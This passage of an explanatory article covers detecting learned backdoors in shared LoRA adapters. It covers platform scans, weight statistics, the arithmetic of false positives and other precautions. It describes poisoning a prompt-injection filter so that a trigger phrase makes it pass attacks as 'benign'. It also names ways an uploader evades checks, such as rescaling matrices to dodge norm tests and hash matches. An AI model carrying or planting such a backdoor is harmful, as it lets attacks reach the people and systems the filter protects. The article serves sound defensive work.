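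Civitai runs similar checks. Its developer guide, *Model versions*, shows that the site's record for each file includes the results of a pickle scan and a virus scan, along with several hashes (short fingerprints computed from the file's contents). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm, and the outlet's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports a later ban on models designed to depict real people. Moderators can apply such rules to what an adapter openly produces, but a hidden payload won't appear in the uploader's description or sample images.

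None of these documented checks is a test for learned backdoors. Either platform may run others that it doesn't publish.

Some scan reports use the word "backdoor" in a different sense. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* and JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describe an architectural backdoor, an extra path from a model's input to its output that a trigger activates. Both refer to ONNX, a format that stores a model's operations as a graph. A low-rank adapter file normally contains only matrices and some descriptive text, so it has no graph to check for such a path.

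These scans show that platforms can check very large numbers of files. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

### What a safe file format guarantees

Sharing weights as safetensors removes most of the danger from pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each matrix's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The numbers follow, and loading them doesn't run any code. Arc en Ciel, a smaller sharing site, prefers this format for image-generating models and doesn't deliver pickle files directly.

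A safe format prevents an attack on the computer that loads the file, but it doesn't restrict what the model does afterwards. A clean and a backdoored adapter from Lelle's experiment both contain 196 pairs of matrices with the same names, shapes and number types, and differ only in their values. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists the checks that its scanner, which anyone can run, performs on safetensors files: a valid header, no suspicious metadata, and matrices that fit together without gaps. Both adapters would pass all of them. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also points out that a malicious model may differ from a harmless one only by a subtle change in its numbers.

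ModelAudit has a separate check that examines the weight values. It looks for output neurons whose weights are unusually large or unlike those of other neurons in the same layer, and it focuses on the final layer. This suits complete classifiers better than adapters, which usually don't change the final layer. ModelAudit also skips this check on large language models by default.

Applying its similarity rule directly to A wouldn't work either, because the rule would flag nearly every row of nearly every adapter. The default setting requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between neurons, but A's rows stay nearly random, and random rows with 1,536 entries typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

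### Evidence of real cases

*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes about 100 models uploaded to Hugging Face that JFrog flagged as dangerous. Around half could hijack objects on the user's device, and around a fifth opened a connection that let an attacker control the device remotely. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the models. All of these attacks relied on code in the model files.

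There is much less evidence about learned backdoors in adapters. Researchers made all the backdoored adapters in the experiments described so far. The survey in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* comes closest to a search for backdoors in public files. Among 13,224 image adapters with detailed training records, 1.9% had a rare trigger word that appeared with only a minority of the training images. Only 22 adapters combined a rare trigger word with regularisation images.

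That recipe would suit a backdoor, but DreamBooth, a well-known and legitimate method for teaching an image model one person or object, uses the same combination, so the 22 adapters are not confirmed backdoors. The survey could also have missed real ones, because uploaders can delete or falsify the training record. Only 21% of the 63,288 adapters in the full survey had a detailed record.

A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare, since the scans that platforms document can't find them. If one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored, a search would need a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 30 clean adapters in that sample, and someone would have to investigate each one.

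### Checking one downloaded adapter

Suppose a user has downloaded a language-model adapter that filters prompts, and wants to check it before use. The weight-based part of the check has four steps:

1. Read the configuration file, which names the base model, the rank r, the constant α and the types of matrix the adapter modifies. (Hugging Face's adapter library saves it as adapter_config.json, although Lelle calls it peft_config.json.)
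2. Compare these claims with the weights.
3. Compute the size and the singular values of each update.
4. Compare the results with clean adapters for the same base model, with the same rank and modified matrices and a similar task.

The second step catches simple mistakes. A has r rows, so its shape gives the rank, and the other dimensions give the width of the base model. An adapter for all seven matrices in each layer has 196 pairs for both Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the smaller model's width is 1,536 and the larger one's is 3,584. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so the same kind of adapter has 112 pairs. Shapes can't distinguish two versions of one model, such as the original and a chat version, so the user has to rely on the configuration file for that.

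The user should also check for anything the test leaves out. Some adapter files contain complete replacement layers, listed in the configuration under "modules_to_save", and a statistic computed from BA does not cover them.

An uploader can disguise an adapter so that it is compared with the wrong references. A rank-8 update fits in a rank-16 file if the extra rows and columns contain only zeros, though a user can detect this by counting the nonzero singular values. The uploader can also halve every B and double α, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but halves Lelle's norm statistic unless the user includes the factor α/r in the calculation.

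The third step is quick because it never requires the full update. For the norm, the user can calculate

‖BA‖_F² = trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

where both matrices in brackets are only r by r, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the update [3 0; 4 0], B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 0). Then BᵀB = 25 and AAᵀ = 1, so the norm is √25 = 5. Lelle's norm test takes under a second for the small Qwen model. The QR shortcut gives the singular values with matrices just as small.

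### Where the user gets stuck

The result is a number with no threshold to compare it against. Suppose the norm statistic of a rank-16 adapter is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. In Lelle's experiments, that would be lower than the value for every rank-16 adapter for the small Qwen model, clean or poisoned, but far higher than the value for every adapter for the 7B model. If the user's base model is neither of these, the number could be normal or very unusual. The same applies to spectral entropy and the share of the largest singular value.

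Public reference adapters cover only a few cases. Sun and colleagues released PEFTGuard's code and the PADBench collection, but PADBench uses old language models, such as Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, and has no reference adapters that modify the MLP. Pitzalis and colleagues promise to release Z-PEFT's code once a venue accepts their work. Lelle gives the address of a public repository for code and data and promises to release the trained adapters too. Lelle's adapters would help someone with an adapter for the same small Qwen model and the same filtering task, though only four clean ones are rank 16.

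The user could train the missing references. If the threshold is the highest clean score, as in Lelle's test, 19 clean adapters for the same task would give an expected false positive rate of 5%. But a user with the data and equipment to train those 19 adapters could use one of them instead of the download. Training references makes more sense for someone who will check many adapters for the same model, or who needs a feature of the downloaded adapter that they can't reproduce.

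Running the adapter is often more informative for a single file than analyzing its weights. Because the weight statistics failed on the 7B model, Lelle recommends using the probe battery there instead. If an irrelevant phrase makes a filter approve half of all attacks, that is clearly suspicious even without a calibrated threshold. Normal answers to every phrase show only that those phrases don't activate a backdoor.

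If the uploader has merged the adapter into a complete model and the original base model is public, subtracting the base weights from the merged ones recovers the update, apart from rounding errors. Lelle considers the update unrecoverable after merging, which is too pessimistic in this case. The rounding errors can matter, though. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the updates in Lelle's small Qwen adapters had typical entries of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A threshold set on unmerged adapters may therefore not apply to updates recovered this way.

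### What a platform could build

A platform can reuse its reference adapters to check thousands of uploads, so the work of making them is easier to justify. It would need a separate set for every common combination of base model, rank and modified matrices.

The survey in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* gives some idea of how many combinations there are for image adapters. The table covers the adapters for which each property was known.

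| Property | Most common values |
|---|---|
| Base model family | FLUX 68.7%, SDXL 18.5%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 4.0% |
| Rank | 16: 47.4%, 4: 17.5%, 32: 14.8%, 64: 5.2% |
| Modified matrices | attention and feed-forward or projection 64.2%, feed-forward or projection only 20.5%, attention only 13.1% |

A platform that covered three base families, three ranks (4, 16 and 32) and three choices of matrices would need 27 banks of labelled adapters, one for each combination. If the three properties are independent, these banks would cover about 71% of the adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 labelled adapters for calibration. With that many per bank, the platform would have to train 13,500 adapters, slightly more than PADBench contains. The real number would be higher, because each family in the survey combines several base models. A detector that works across ranks, as PEFTGuard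 mostly does, would need fewer banks.

The last row of the table also shows that the choice of matrices to test affects how many adapters a platform can check. About a fifth of these image adapters have no attention updates, so a platform that tests only those updates would have to report these adapters as untested.

A platform could use adapters it already hosts as references instead of training every reference itself. If one in 1,000 is backdoored, a bank of 1,000 uploads would contain about one, which would hardly affect a threshold at the 99th percentile. Real uploads also vary in the ways that matter for false positives, such as task, training length and software. But they provide no labelled backdoors for training a classifier. An attacker could also upload many unusual but harmless adapters to raise the threshold, so the platform should limit how many references come from one account.

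The weight test would need very little compute. At one second each, 100,000 adapters take 28 hours on one processor thread, and more elaborate spectral detectors need only a few seconds per adapter on a larger machine. Probing requires running the model, so a platform would probe only the adapters that the weight test flags. If the test flags 1,100 of the 100,000, probing them with Lelle's list of 21 phrases and 60 inputs would take about 1.4 million short runs, compared with 126 million for all 100,000. The platform could put new uploads through the same process as they arrive, alongside the malware scan.

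### How many flags would be right

As in the earlier example with 10,000 adapters, most flags from the weight test would probably be false alarms. Let π be the share of adapters that are backdoored, R the share of backdoored adapters that the test catches, and F the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 adapters are backdoored and the test catches 95 of them. The table shows the test's precision at different false positive rates.

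| False positive rate | Clean adapters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms in their tests on 50 clean adapters. The second row uses the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate from those tests, which corresponds to nearly 5,800 false alarms among 100,000 adapters. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, and a limit of 0.01% would require about 30,000.

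The share of backdoored adapters matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were backdoored instead of 100, about half the adapters flagged by the test with a 1% false positive rate would be backdoored.

False alarms take time to review. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 1,094 flags at a false positive rate of 1%, the work takes 547 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. JFrog (2025), which sells a competing product, complained that existing model scanners already produced a staggering number of false positives. When one file fails the malware scan, Hugging Face warns everyone who visits the repository. Showing such a warning based on a weight test alone would mislabel about ten honest uploaders for every attacker.

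Probing the flagged adapters could improve precision considerably. Suppose the probes catch 80% of the 95 backdoored adapters and wrongly flag 1% of the 999 clean ones. That leaves 76 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 88% of the flags are correct. This assumes that clean adapters with unusual weights are no more likely than other clean adapters to trigger a false flag, which nobody has checked on public adapters.

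A detector can also have high precision and still miss most backdoored adapters. If most attackers choose triggers unlike anything on the list, the probes might catch only 20% of the backdoored adapters. The platform would then have 19 correct flags and the same 10 false ones, so about two thirds of its flags would still be right, but 81 of the 100 backdoored adapters would remain on the site. To measure the detection rate, the platform would need to plant its own test adapters, with new triggers and payloads that the people running the detector don't know in advance.

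The same arithmetic applies to a user's single adapter. In this example, the chance that it is backdoored is one in 1,000 before any test. If it passes a test that catches 95% of backdoors, the chance falls to about one in 20,000. If the test catches only half of the backdoors that attackers actually use, it falls only to about one in 2,000. Passing is therefore most reassuring when the detector works on new attacks, but the evidence is weakest for those attacks.

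### Measures that need no detector

The simplest precaution that doesn't require testing for backdoors is to use adapters from known publishers. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their commits with a cryptographic key, which lets others confirm who made them. Hugging Face notes that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Signing protects against an impostor who uploads a file under a trusted name, but not against a malicious publisher or an honest one who has merged in someone else's backdoored adapter.

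Hashes can only show whether files are identical. Civitai lets anyone look up a file by its hash, so a user can confirm that a copy from another site matches the one on Civitai. Once someone has identified a backdoored adapter, a platform can also use its hash to find and remove exact copies. An attacker can easily avoid a match by doubling B and halving A, which changes the hash but not the adapter's behaviour.

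Published training data would let a user look for the poisoned examples directly. Lelle's poisoned set had 571 examples, few enough to read through, and 25 obvious attacks labelled "benign" after the same odd phrase would stand out. Subtler poisoning in a dataset of a million examples would be much harder to spot. The uploader may also have used different data from what they published. With the code, settings and random seed, someone could retrain the adapter and compare the two files, but small differences in hardware or software might keep them from matching exactly.

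Users who train their own adapters don't have to trust an unknown uploader. This is realistic for small tasks, since Lelle trained all the study's adapters on a single desktop-sized machine. It doesn't help if the training data come from a stranger and already contain the backdoor. On the 7B Qwen model, adding seven poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones gave an average attack success rate of 66%, and adding ten gave 85%.

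A lower rank offers a little protection against poisoned data. When Lelle trained the small Qwen model with 25 poisoned examples, attack success was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was about 96% at rank 8 and no better at the higher ranks. A trigger that works half the time is still a serious problem, and an attacker who controls the data could probably compensate with more poisoned examples.

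The remaining option is to limit the damage a backdoor could do. A model that only sorts film reviews can at worst give a wrong label, whereas one that can send email or run commands could leak data or delete files. Users can give a model with an untrusted adapter only the tools and information its task requires, and have a person or a separate program approve anything irreversible. A runtime filter such as LoRAScan can also reject some triggered prompts. The main precaution for a prompt-injection filter like Lelle's is not to rely on it alone, so the system behind it should still refuse dangerous requests that the filter labels "benign".
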